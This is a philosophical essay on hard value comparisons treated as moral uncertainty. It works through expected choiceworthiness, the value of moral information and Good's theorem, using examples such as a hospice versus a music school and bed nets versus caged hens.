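# The value of moral information and deference when hard comparisons are treated as uncertainty

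## Hard comparisons and the proposal to treat them as uncertainty

A comparison is hard when neither of two options seems better than the other, yet the two do not seem equally good. Philosophers disagree about what makes such comparisons hard. One proposal is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, but the people comparing them do not know which. Anyone who accepts this has some reason to look for moral information, which is an argument, experience, testimony or anything else that should change how confident a person is in a fundamental moral claim. They may even have a reason to let someone else decide. How strong these reasons are depends on what a hard comparison is and on how a person should choose while still ignorant.

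Suppose that a city has money for one new institution, and the councillors must choose between a hospice and a music school. They know how many people would die in less pain, how many children would learn an instrument, and what each building would cost to run, but they don't know how much one good matters against the other. After long discussion, neither project seems better to them. Then a donor offers to add a little to the hospice grant, enough for decent chairs in the family room. The hospice with the larger grant is plainly better than the hospice without it, so if the two projects had been exactly equal, the chairs should have settled the choice in the hospice's favour. But the councillors still can't decide.

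In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) lists other pairs of this kind, such as a career in accounting and one in skydiving, or a duty to keep a promise and a requirement to avoid causing unnecessary pain. She thinks it very plausible that moral dilemmas arise from hard comparisons.

### The small-improvement argument

The councillors' reaction to the chairs is the raw material of the small-improvement argument, which concludes that two options are not equal because slightly improving one does not make it better than the other. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later took it up. In Chang's form, applied to the city, it runs:

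1. The hospice is neither better nor worse than the music school.
2. The hospice with the larger grant is better than the hospice.
3. The hospice with the larger grant is not better than the music school.
4. So the hospice is not better than the school, not worse than it, and not equally good.

All the comparisons have to concern the same thing, which here is how good a use of the city's money each project would be. Otherwise the premises could all be true in different senses, and no conclusion would follow from them.

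Premise 1 rules out "better" and "worse", and premises 2 and 3 together rule out "equal". If the hospice and the school were equally good, anything better than the hospice would also be better than the school. The larger hospice is better than the hospice, so it would have to be better than the school, which contradicts premise 3. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject the conclusion but agree that it follows from the premises, provided that "at least as good as" is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C).

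That proviso matters because the argument can be run in reverse. Thomas Raleigh assumes that one of the three ordinary relations always holds, and concludes from the same judgements that transitivity fails. So the argument can persuade only people who already have a reason to keep transitivity. Most people in this debate do, and they argue about the premises instead. Gustafsson and Espinoza argued that the two main premises of the version about preferences conflict with each other. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) answers this objection by modifying one of the premises.

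Premise 2 is hard to doubt. Premises 1 and 3 are easier to doubt because they rest on how the comparison seems. A councillor who cannot tell whether the larger hospice is better than the school has not learned that it isn't. Chang herself calls this objection simple but powerful. Perhaps people facing a hard case can rationally judge only that they are uncertain.

### Four readings of a hard comparison

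The ignorance view accepts that objection. One of the three ordinary relations holds between the hospice and the school, but we do not know which. Whichever it is, the small-improvement argument has a false premise. If one project is better, premise 1 is false. If they are exactly equal, premise 1 is true and premise 3 is false, because the chairs break the tie. The councillors cannot tell which premise is false, so every premise looks acceptable to them. In a later article, Chang (2017) lists lack of information first among three seemingly attractive answers to the question of what makes a choice hard.

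A second reading appeals to vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in the version Chang describes, it is neither true nor false that one project is better or that they are equal. Dorr and colleagues also appeal to vagueness, but they insist that one option is better or the two are equal. They compare the premises to the remark that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not *not* bald either. People who say this mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, which is not a contradiction. Likewise, "the larger hospice is not better than the school" may express only that it is not definitely better. Read that way, the premises can all be true while one project is in fact better, which is very close to the ignorance view.

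Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, which holds when two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. To argue for it, she supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a row of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect of creativity. Mozart is obviously far more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small step in one respect could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If no step does so, Mozart and Michelangelo are also comparable, by some relation other than better, worse or equal.

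Finally, incomparability is the absence of any positive value relation between two options. In Chang's usage, a positive relation describes how two things are related ("better than"), while a negative one describes only how they are not ("not worse than"). If the hospice and the school are incomparable, only negative relations hold between them. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) treats insensitivity to small improvements as a defining feature of incomparability that distinguishes it from equal goodness. But parity also has that feature, and both ignorance and vagueness can leave people just as reluctant to rank two options after a small improvement to one of them. The chairs are therefore good evidence that the councillors do not regard the two projects as equal, but they don't help much in choosing among the four readings.

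Chang does not think that ignorance can explain every hard comparison. Someone comparing a sharp, pungent coffee with a soothing jasmine tea may judge that neither tastes better to them, and judge the same of the coffee and a slightly more fragrant jasmine. They don't seem to be missing anything, since they have tasted the drinks and the only question is how the drinks taste to them. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, would dispute even this case, because they deny that people always know their own preferences. Someone might prefer one of two dinners without detecting that preference. In any event, nobody can judge the best use of a city's money with the authority that a drinker has about how drinks taste to them.

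Another of Chang's cases is closer to the councillors' position. An appointments committee compares the writings of two philosophers, argues over them in detail, collects opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither body of work shows more talent. Chang holds that the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. A defender of the ignorance view has to explain why careful people so often make this judgement if it is false. Part of an explanation comes from how people should choose when they are uncertain.

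### Credence and expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, study people who know all the relevant facts and still do not know what they morally ought to do. In one of their examples, Alice has £20, which she could spend on a pleasant dinner or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in either case but is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

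The proposal uses two quantities to describe someone like Alice. Her credence in a moral hypothesis is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A credence is precise if a single number represents it and imprecise if a set of numbers does. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given hypothesis. A hypothesis can be a complete moral theory or a single claim about the options at hand, such as that musical education matters more than it first appears.

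Expected choiceworthiness is the average of an option's choiceworthiness across the hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by the agent's credence in it. For an option A and hypotheses 1, 2 and so on, with credences p₁, p₂ and so on:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

MacAskill and colleagues defend a default rule of choosing the option for which this number is highest. Sepielli (2010), in *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'*, rejects the alternative of choosing whatever is most likely to be right, because it ignores how bad the errors would be. A councillor who is 60 per cent sure that the school is slightly better, and 40 per cent sure that it is a terrible waste, should not fund it just because it is more likely to be the better option.

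The average makes sense only if each hypothesis fixes how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better, and the hypotheses share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues depart from the default where these conditions fail. They fail, for example, when a moral theory treats some values as incomparable, since no single scale of numbers can represent its ranking. On the ignorance view, this problem does not arise for the hospice and the school, because every hypothesis ranks them. The view does not by itself determine the sizes of the differences, and the model that follows stipulates them.

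### The hospice and the school in numbers

Let the hospice be worth 0, as a reference point. Let the school be worth either 10 more than the hospice or 10 less, with a credence of one half in each. The donor's top-up adds 1 to the hospice on both hypotheses, because better chairs are worth the same however much music matters.

| Option | If the school is better (credence ½) | If the school is worse (credence ½) | Expected choiceworthiness |
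|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Music school | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Hospice with larger grant | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Before the donor appears, the hospice and the school have the same expected choiceworthiness. But the councillors are certain that the two are not equally good, since the school is better by 10 on one hypothesis and worse by 10 on the other. So the model reproduces a hard comparison, in which each option has an even chance of being better and the councillors have no credence in a tie.

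The top-up raises the hospice's expected choiceworthiness from 0 to 1, while the school's stays at 0. But the probability that the hospice is the better project remains one half. With or without the top-up, the hospice is better only if the school is worth −10 rather than +10, and the probability of that is one half. The same would be true with a top-up worth 9. Only an improvement of more than 10 would make the councillors sure that the hospice is better.

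A councillor can therefore sincerely say, "I don't believe that the larger hospice is better than the school", and the ignorance view predicts that they will. This partly explains the appeal of premise 3. The explanation is incomplete because premise 3 requires that the larger hospice not be better, and the councillor only lacks the belief that it is. Chang's committee members thought they had reached the stronger judgement, that one option was not better than the other. On the ignorance view, they confused not believing that it was better with believing that it was not. That is an easy mistake to make, but the model gives no evidence that they made it.

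If the councillors must choose now and they maximize expected choiceworthiness, they should fund the larger hospice. In general, it isn't odd to prefer an option without judging it better. Dorr and colleagues give the example of someone who has middling confidence that one option is much better and is sure that the other is at most slightly better. That person could naturally prefer the first. Hare, in "Take the Sugar" (2010), calls people "sweetening-insensitive" if they lack a preference between two things and still lack one after a small bonus is added to one of them. In the model, the councillors' opinion about which project is better is insensitive to sweetening, but a small bonus should still affect which one they choose.

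This result depends partly on the even credences. With credence p that the school is better, its expected choiceworthiness is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At p = 0.55 the school comes out at 1, level with the larger hospice, and at p = 0.6 it comes out at 2, which makes it the better option despite the top-up. A top-up of 1 decides the matter in the hospice's favour only if p lies between 0.5 and 0.55. Below that range the hospice was already the better option, and above it the top-up is too small to outweigh the school's advantage. Exact ties in expected choiceworthiness will be rare, so on this approach nearly every hard comparison has an option that the agent should choose, even if the agent would struggle to say which.

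### Why the implication troubles people

Many people think that the councillors may fund either project, and that a few chairs do not change this. Tucker (2023), in *Parity, Pluralism, and Permissible Partiality*, makes the point with a choice between saving five strangers and respecting the right of a man called Jerry not to be beaten up. Tucker argues that if either is permissible, either is still permissible when the beating would save six strangers, or when Jerry would be insulted as well as beaten. The extra life does not settle that choice, but it would if nothing else were at stake, since someone who could save either five strangers or six must save the six. Tucker does think that one would have to beat up Jerry to save a million lives.

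Tucker argues against the view that any two reasons are either equally weighty or one is weightier, and that people must always do what they have weightier reason to do. On that view, two options are both permissible only when the reasons for them are exactly equal, so the smallest addition to either side makes that option required. A requirement to maximize expected choiceworthiness has the same consequence, because expected values are ordinary numbers. At even credences, a top-up worth 0.01 would require the councillors to choose the improved option, just as one worth 9 would.

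Someone who holds the ignorance view can soften this. Dorr and colleagues distinguish what a person ought to do from what they are required to do, since it makes sense to say "You ought to do it, but you don't have to." They accept that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do, but deny that everything else is therefore forbidden. The councillors could then be making a mistake by funding the school without doing anything impermissible. This answers the complaint about permission, but not the objection of those who think that funding the school would not be a mistake at all. For them, the example of the chairs is still an argument for parity or incomparability. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, even suggest that such arguments make trouble for rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete, as the ignorance view holds.

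The advice to fund the larger hospice was for councillors who must choose now. If they follow it, they have an even chance of passing over a school that is better by 9. On the ignorance view, there is a fact about whether they have done so, and they might discover it by thinking more or by talking to someone who has worked in both places. They might even let that person decide. Each option requires giving up some time, money or control, so if the councillors' problem is ignorance, we can ask how much they should give up to resolve it.

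## How to calculate what moral information is worth

Suppose that, before they vote, the councillors could find out for certain whether the music school is better than the hospice. If it is better, they would fund it and get 10. If it is worse, they would fund the hospice and get 0. They give each answer a credence of one half, so an informed choice is worth 5 on average, while an immediate choice is worth 0. The answer is therefore worth 5 to them, and they should be willing to give up anything less than that to get it.

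MacAskill and colleagues borrow this calculation from decision analysis, where people use it to work out such things as how much an ice-cream seller should pay for a weather forecast. They apply it to moral information. The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning minus the expected value of choosing now. If an inquiry could have the results e₁, e₂ and so on, then:

Value of information = P(e₁) × (highest EC after e₁) + P(e₂) × (highest EC after e₂) + … − (highest EC now)

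P(e₁) is the agent's current credence that the inquiry will have the result e₁. The highest EC after e₁ is the expected choiceworthiness of the best option, calculated with the credences the agent would then have. The formula doesn't include the price of the inquiry, so the answer would still be worth 5 to the councillors if they could get it for free.

The formula assumes that the agent will act on what they learn. A council that always votes as the mayor wishes gains nothing from moral information, however good it is. MacAskill and colleagues leave aside peace of mind, which might be a reason to want an answer even when it wouldn't change the agent's decision.

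The donor's chairs add 1 to the value of the hospice, so the councillors should fund it if they must vote today. That choice is worth 1. An informed choice is worth 10 if the school is better and 1 if it is worse, or 5.5 on average. Learning which is better is therefore worth 4.5, only a tenth less than it was without the chairs.

The same holds for larger top-ups. Information helps only if the school turns out to be better, which has a probability of one half. It then raises the result from the value of the top-up, s, to 10, so the information is worth ½ × (10 − s). It is worth 0.5 with a top-up of 9 and nothing with a top-up of 10, because the larger hospice is then at least as good as the school on either hypothesis, and no answer could give the councillors a reason to change their vote.

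If the councillors are instead certain that the hospice and the school are equally good, the two projects again have the same expected choiceworthiness, but information about which is better is worth 0, since neither is. Councillors lose nothing by tossing a coin between equal projects, but they lose 5 on average if they toss one over a hard comparison when they could have had the answer for free. Councillors who give a credence of 0.2 to an exact tie and 0.4 to each of the other hypotheses should value the answer at 4.

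### Advice that may be wrong

Nobody can give the councillors a certain answer. Suppose that they can ask someone who has worked in both kinds of institution, and that this adviser is right with probability r, whichever project is better. Let r be at least one half. Since the councillors start with even credences, they expect her to recommend either project with equal probability. If she recommends the school, their credence that it is better rises to r, and its expected choiceworthiness becomes 10r − 10(1 − r), which is 10(2r − 1). If she recommends the hospice, they fund the hospice and get 0. The value of asking her is therefore half of 10(2r − 1):

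Value of asking = 5(2r − 1)

Advice that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 4, and advice that is right 75 per cent of the time is worth 2.5. Advice no better than a coin toss is worth nothing. Any advice that is right more than half the time has some value here because the councillors start from an exact tie, which even weak evidence can break.

The larger grant puts the hospice ahead at the start, so a recommendation of the school should change the vote only if 10(2r − 1) is more than 1, which means that r must be above 0.55. Above that threshold, the advice is worth 10r − 5.5, or 3.5 at a reliability of 90 per cent. The further ahead one option is at the start, the more reliable a source has to be to be worth consulting.

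### Malaria nets and laying hens

MacAskill and colleagues work through a case in which one option initially looks much better than the other. The leader of a foundation has $10 million to give either to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, or to campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. She is certain of consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters. She believes that $100 spent on nets provides one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in very good health, and that $100 spent on the campaigns lets 3,800 hens live for a year outside a cage.

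She is 99 per cent sure that sparing hens the cage does them no good that matters morally, and has a credence of 1 per cent that sparing one hen is worth a hundredth of a QALY. The nets grant is worth 100,000 QALYs. The hens grant would be worth 3.8 million QALYs if hens matter, so its expected worth is 38,000 QALYs. For now, she should fund the nets.

If she could learn for certain whether hens matter, she would have a 99 per cent chance of funding the nets as before and gaining nothing, and a 1 per cent chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million QALYs. The information is therefore worth 1 per cent of 3.7 million, or 37,000 QALYs. At $100 per QALY, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of the $10 million. If the money had to come out of a fixed budget, she should be willing to spend up to about 27 per cent of that budget on the inquiry.

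More realistically, she could find out what most moral philosophers think after studying the question. The value of this information depends on how often she thinks the majority is right. The table gives exact results, which differ slightly from those of MacAskill and colleagues, who round the credences in intermediate steps.

| How often the majority is right | Chance that it sides with the hens | Her credence that hens matter if it does | Worth of the hens grant at that credence | Value of asking |
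|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 3,800,000 QALYs | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 316,667 QALYs | $2.34 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 111,765 QALYs | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 87,500 QALYs | 0 |

If the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, most majorities that say hens matter would still be mistaken, because the leader starts out so sure that hens don't matter. The majority correctly says that hens matter in 0.9 per cent of cases and wrongly says so in 9.9 per cent. Hearing that verdict still raises her credence that hens matter to 8.3 per cent, which is enough to make her switch. If the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the verdict doesn't raise her credence enough. She would fund the nets whatever the philosophers thought, so there is no point in asking them.

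To reach the break-even point, the majority must be right about 73 per cent of the time. If hens matter, their grant is worth 38 times as much as the nets grant, so the two grants have equal expected value when her credence that hens matter is 1 in 38. Her credence starts at 1 in 100, so her odds must rise from 1:99 to 1:37, a factor of 99/37, or about 2.7. A majority that is right with probability r sides with the hens with probability r if they matter and 1 − r if they don't, so its support multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). Setting this equal to 99/37 gives r = 99/136, or about 0.728.

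### Sophie's career

The second case in the book is about time. Sophie comes from a poor family and has won a scholarship to a top university. As a lawyer, she could improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each. As an aid worker, she could save 100 lives in developing countries but do nothing for her family. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they matter equally.

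If family matters more, saving one stranger is assigned a value of 1, and a career in law is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100, or 660. MacAskill and colleagues hold the value of helping the family fixed across hypotheses, so if everyone matters equally, law is still worth 660 but each stranger saved is worth 100. Aid work then has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000, or 595, which is less than 660, so Sophie should become a lawyer. If she learned that everyone matters equally, she would switch to aid work and gain 10,000 − 660, or 9,340. She thinks this is 5 per cent likely, so perfect information is worth 0.05 × 9,340, or 467.

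An informed career is therefore worth 660 + 467 = 1,127 on average, against 660 for an uninformed one. Sophie would break even if her informed career were 58.6 per cent as long, so she should be willing to spend up to 41.4 per cent of her working time studying ethics, or a little over 16 years out of 40. MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend 16 years of study. Sophie might learn most of what she needs in a few, and long study can close off careers. People also tend to do more good late in their careers, so if studying takes years off the end, she gives up more good per year than the average suggests.

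MacAskill and colleagues say that all of these credences are invented. They chose the leader's to represent, in very simplified form, what the heads of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy believed at one time. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) used other invented numbers for a similar foundation case, and the share of the budget worth spending on moral information was nearly two-fifths. Sophie's result is just as sensitive to the numbers chosen. If her credence that everyone matters equally were 1 per cent instead of 5, perfect information would be worth about 12 per cent of her working time, or five years.

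The choice of a common unit makes an even bigger difference. We could represent the hypothesis that everyone matters equally by holding the value of a stranger fixed and lowering the value of a family member to match. Aid work is then worth 100 on both hypotheses, while law is worth only 6.6 on the impartial one. Discovering that everyone matters equally would gain Sophie 93.4 instead of 9,340, and perfect information would be worth less than four months of her time. MacAskill and colleagues accept both ways of setting the unit when they compare human with animal welfare, and leave the credence each deserves to moral argument. The two cases therefore show that moral information can be worth a great deal, but they are not estimates of its worth to any real person.

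### Good's theorem

A general theorem explains why none of these values came out negative. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that choosing after seeing free evidence never has lower expected utility than choosing at once. Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome. When the evidence is moral, choiceworthiness replaces utility. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), the logician Janina Hosiasson had already published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note.

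The proof starts from the option that looks best now, which the agent can still choose whatever the evidence turns out to be. After each possible result, the agent picks the best option by their new credences, so by those credences the choice is at least as good as the original option. Weighted by the present probability of each result, the original option's new expected values average out to its present one, because an agent who updates properly cannot expect evidence to raise or lower it overall. So the informed choice must do at least as well on average. It does strictly better if the agent gives some credence to a result after which the original option would no longer be among the best. For the councillors, the larger hospice is worth 1 whichever answer they get, but after one of the two answers they could choose a school worth 10 instead.

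The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still lead someone to a worse result. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to them. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so they plan to stay in. If they then learn that it is not raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so they go. If it turns out to be windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had by staying in. Good's proof shows only that, by the agent's own credences, such losses cannot outweigh the gains.

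The theorem also depends on several assumptions. As Pettigrew states it, the evidence must be true, and exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence must be correct in each possibility. The agent must also conditionalize, which means that their new credences are the ones they previously had on the supposition that the evidence was true. Neth (2025) discusses the theorem in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a paper on whether an AI agent would let a human switch it off. Neth explains that evidence is free in the required sense only if learning it doesn't change the agent's options or how much they value the outcomes. Agents must also be certain that they will conditionalize, and some agents who don't maximize expected utility can rationally refuse free evidence.

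London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add the condition that the agent's choice must not affect which state of the world is actual. Moral questions usually meet this condition more easily than empirical ones, since the councillors' vote doesn't change how much music matters. But other people's reactions can still mean that a study isn't free, even if the adviser charges nothing. For example, the owner of the site might raise the price on hearing that the council has commissioned one. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false when it is stated without qualifications.

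Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, raises a doubt about the step from empirical to moral evidence. He argues that the principle that learning normative truths is instrumentally valuable is inconsistent with the same principle about empirical truths. This conflict cannot arise in the councillors' model, where every hypothesis assigns values on one scale. The councillors could average over facts and moral hypotheses in the same way, so Good's proof would cover both kinds of learning. The conflict could arise for someone who is also unsure how to choose under risk, because that person has no settled rule for taking the average. We should therefore be careful about extending the framework to every normative question, but the conflict does not undermine the value of 5.

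### The cost of waiting

In practice, inquiry takes time. Suppose waiting for the adviser's report lowers the value of the outcome by c, whichever project is better. The councillors should then wait only if 5(2r − 1) is greater than c, which means that r must be greater than ½ + c/10. If c is 2, they should wait only for advice that is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

The donor might also withdraw the offer if the councillors don't accept it today. If perfect information is available, they should give up the chairs, because an informed choice without them is worth 5 and accepting now is worth 1.

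Inquiry usually comes in stages, so the councillors need to know when to stop as well as whether to start. London and Mohseni study people who clarify their values by drawing finer distinctions among their options, such as the different ways a city could fund a music school. They prove that if every step costs the same and the expected gains shrink towards zero, such a person should continue until the next step's cost exceeds its expected gain. This suggests that Sophie should decide each year whether to keep studying, rather than set aside 16 years at the start.

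Waiting is most attractive when one option cannot be undone. MacAskill's thesis gives human extinction as an extreme example. Suppose that we have a credence of 0.8 that the existence of additional people is bad and 0.2 that it is equally good, that 200 trillion people will live if humanity survives, and that 300 years of research would settle the question. If more people are bad, waiting adds 30 billion lives, an expected loss of 24 billion. If more people are good, waiting preserves 200 trillion lives, an expected gain of 40 trillion. So even someone who thinks that extinction would probably be good has strong reason to prevent it for now. The argument requires that we will learn more from research, since otherwise waiting would do expected harm without any benefit.

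### Whether changes of view are evidence

The formula needs an estimate of how reliable an inquiry will be. For someone's own study of ethics, MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how long the person has studied, how often their views have changed, and how much their decisions have improved as a result. People who have never studied ethics could use the record of those who have.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may show overconfidence instead of learning. Someone who is converted by every clever argument will often change their mind without getting closer to the truth. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people are often overconfident about morality and probably react too strongly to new considerations. They reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest, conformity and attachment to the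 status quo. People who study moral philosophy also meet more arguments than they otherwise would. Philosophers are more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, which suggests that study changes people's moral views.

This reply shows that past changes of view could understate the value of inquiry as easily as overstate it, but not which error is more common. The point about philosophers is weak because people who already hold such views may be more likely to take up philosophy.

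Overreaction can also do more harm than the reply suggests. Suppose the foundation's leader believes the majority of philosophers is right 90 per cent of the time, when it is right only 70 per cent of the time. She will switch to the hens whenever the majority supports them, although she would do better to keep funding the nets. On average, she does 3,800 QALYs less good than if she had never asked. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent's credences already reflect how much the evidence is worth. For people who misjudge their sources, even free moral information can have negative value.

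### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The value of information grows in proportion to the stakes, and the formula sets no upper limit. Suppose the foundation's leader has a credence of only one in a million that hens matter, but that if they do, sparing one hen from a cage is worth 100 QALYs. Her credence is 10,000 times smaller than before and the possible value is 10,000 times larger, so the expected value of the hens grant is still 38,000 QALYs. Perfect information is now worth almost 38,000 QALYs, slightly more than in the original case, so she should be willing to pay nearly $3.8 million for it, even though she is almost certain that it won't change her decision. If she asks philosophers who are right 90 per cent of the time and they say that hens matter, her credence rises to about nine in a million, and she should move the whole $10 million to the hens grant.

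Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, some prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than having the good for certain. MacAskill acknowledged in his thesis that people might reasonably doubt expected-value reasoning when probabilities are very small, and the 2020 book raises the same worry about very small credences in moral views with very high stakes.

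Rejecting fanaticism also causes problems. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that anyone who rejects it must give up either the transitivity of moral betterness or a weak principle about trade-offs. They may even have to accept judgements they know they would reject if they learned more. That would be awkward for anyone who values moral information, since learning is supposed to improve a person's judgements. Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism.

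The councillors can leave this dispute open, because their credences are even and they can gain at most 10, so the value of 5 doesn't depend on a remote possibility. However, somebody must be able to tell them, with better than even reliability, how much music matters.

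## Ignorance that inquiry can remove and ignorance that it cannot

One of the two projects may be better even if nobody can find out which. The number of people who crossed London Bridge on 3 June 1750 was either odd or even, but if nobody counted them, a historian could only guess, and would be right half the time. The councillors should pay nothing for an adviser who can only guess which project is better, however much is at stake.

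Therefore, even if the councillors are only ignorant of the answer, they should pay to find out only if they could obtain some evidence that bears on it, even weakly. Philosophers who defend the ignorance view have mostly tried to show that an answer exists, which doesn't establish that such evidence is available.

### The argument from comparative language

Dorr and colleagues argue that all comparative expressions in ordinary language, such as "better", "funnier" and "healthier", obey a principle they call Comparability. For "better", this means that if each of two things is at least as good as itself, then one of them is at least as good as the other. The condition about self-comparison excludes nonsensical questions, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two.

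Dorr and colleagues' first argument starts from the common inference that if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. If two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false, yet the inference seems to hold whatever the papers are like. An opponent might reply that anyone who compares two papers assumes they are comparable. They test this reply with conditionals. A teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A minus for the course. Nobody would object that the teacher had assumed the papers were comparable, whereas people would object to a remark about Taylor's Ferrari if Taylor might not own one.

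The second argument uses a chain of comparisons. Suppose that a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer are incomparable, and remain so if the clarinettist earns $10 more. The same reasoning should apply to a slightly better-paid pair, and to the next, all the way from bad careers to excellent ones. Somewhere in this chain are two clarinet careers, $10 apart, of which only the better-paid one is good, and a law career that is incomparable with both. But a good career is surely better than one that isn't good. If the law career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career. If it isn't, the better-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the law career cannot be incomparable with both. Opponents could reply that incomparability fails at this point in the chain, but they would then have to say the same at the boundary between good and very good careers, and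 at the one between very good and extremely good careers.

These are strong arguments about the word "better", though Dorr and colleagues allow that philosophers could invent a technical sense of the word that didn't satisfy Comparability. But the arguments don't make the answer to a hard comparison any easier to know, since they would work equally well if nobody had ever had evidence about which of two careers is better. Dorr and colleagues accept that a single cent can make the difference between a career that is good and one that is not, and it is hard to imagine how anyone would discover which cent.

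Comparability may not imply that there is a hidden fact about which project is better. Supervaluationists count a vague sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "One project is better or the two are equal" is true on all of these ways. But if the school is better on some and the hospice is better on others, it is not true that the school is better or true that the hospice is, so an adviser would have no such fact to report.

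Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (2003) offers a different way to avoid hidden facts. One person can see that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full, and another, who can't see it, asks whether it is "pretty full". The first person may hesitate between saying yes, saying no and keeping quiet. On Dorr's no-ignorance theory, this hesitation need not come from ignorance of any fact. If the councillors' hesitation is of this kind, they can accept Comparability and still have nothing to find out.

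### Boundaries that nobody can locate

To get from Comparability to the ignorance view, we need a theory, such as epistemicism, on which borderline questions have answers that we don't know. Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate, so that the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald. According to *Précis of "Vagueness"*, the view's main attraction is that it preserves classical logic and ordinary principles about truth, such as that "Jack is bald" is true just when Jack is bald.

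Dorr and colleagues point out that Flanigan and Halstead (2018) had defended a more limited claim than theirs, that options must be comparable if epistemicism is true. This claim concerns hard comparisons that are borderline cases of "better". Even for these it needs an argument, because an epistemicist could believe in a zone of incomparability with sharp but hidden edges.

If some grant would make the hospice exactly as good as the school, any larger grant would make it better than the school and any smaller one would leave it worse, so there would be no zone of incomparability. Someone who believes in the zone must therefore be certain that no pair of options within it is exactly equal. It is hard to see where this certainty could come from when everything else about each pair is so unclear. Flanigan and Halstead also rely on a principle like the one about good careers in the chain argument.

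A case is usually understood to be borderline only if neither further facts nor a better grasp of the concept would settle it. So anyone who uses epistemicism to show that the hospice and the school are comparable has assumed that inquiry won't settle which is better, even though there is an answer.

### Williamson's margin for error

In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires safety from error. To know something, a person must not be wrong in any sufficiently similar case. A case in which someone calls Jack bald can differ from the actual one in two ways. Jack might have more hair. Or his hair might be the same, but English speakers might use "bald" very slightly differently, so that someone must have less hair to count as bald. Native speakers couldn't detect the change, so they would go on calling Jack bald and would be wrong. Williamson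 thinks this second possibility is what prevents knowledge in borderline cases.

Dorr's *Williamson on Epistemicism* (2005) explains why the first possibility would not be enough. Either a hundred grains of sand can make a heap or they can't, and whichever is true could not have been otherwise, so there is no similar situation in which the fact is different. Moral comparisons are plausibly like this. Once we fix everything about the patients, the pupils and the costs, the school seemingly could not easily have been worse than it is.

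Suppose the school is better and a councillor believes it is. If people had used "better" slightly differently, the word might have stood for a relation that ranks the hospice first. The councillor would not have noticed the difference, and she would have said the same sentence, which would then have been false. So by Williamson's standard, she is right that the school is better but does not know it.

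Magidor and Kearns dispute this standard in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, describing cases in which, they argue, people know something although their belief doesn't meet it. They add that even if knowledge did require meeting the standard, this would not be enough to show that the boundaries of vague words are unknowable. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, criticizes the more general claim that all inexact knowledge needs a margin for error, arguing that it fails where the quantity in question stays the same in all the similar cases. Epistemicists could give up Williamson's explanation and still believe in hidden boundaries, but they would then need another reason to think that inquiry can't find them.

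### Whether a better judge could know

If Williamson is right, it matters whether his argument applies only to people like the councillors or to any judge they could consult. Suppose they could ask someone who had read everything, never tired and could think about the question for centuries. If she had learned the word "better" as everyone else does, she, like the councillors, would not notice a slight change in how people use it. No amount of thought about death and music would help her, because the obstacle is in the language.

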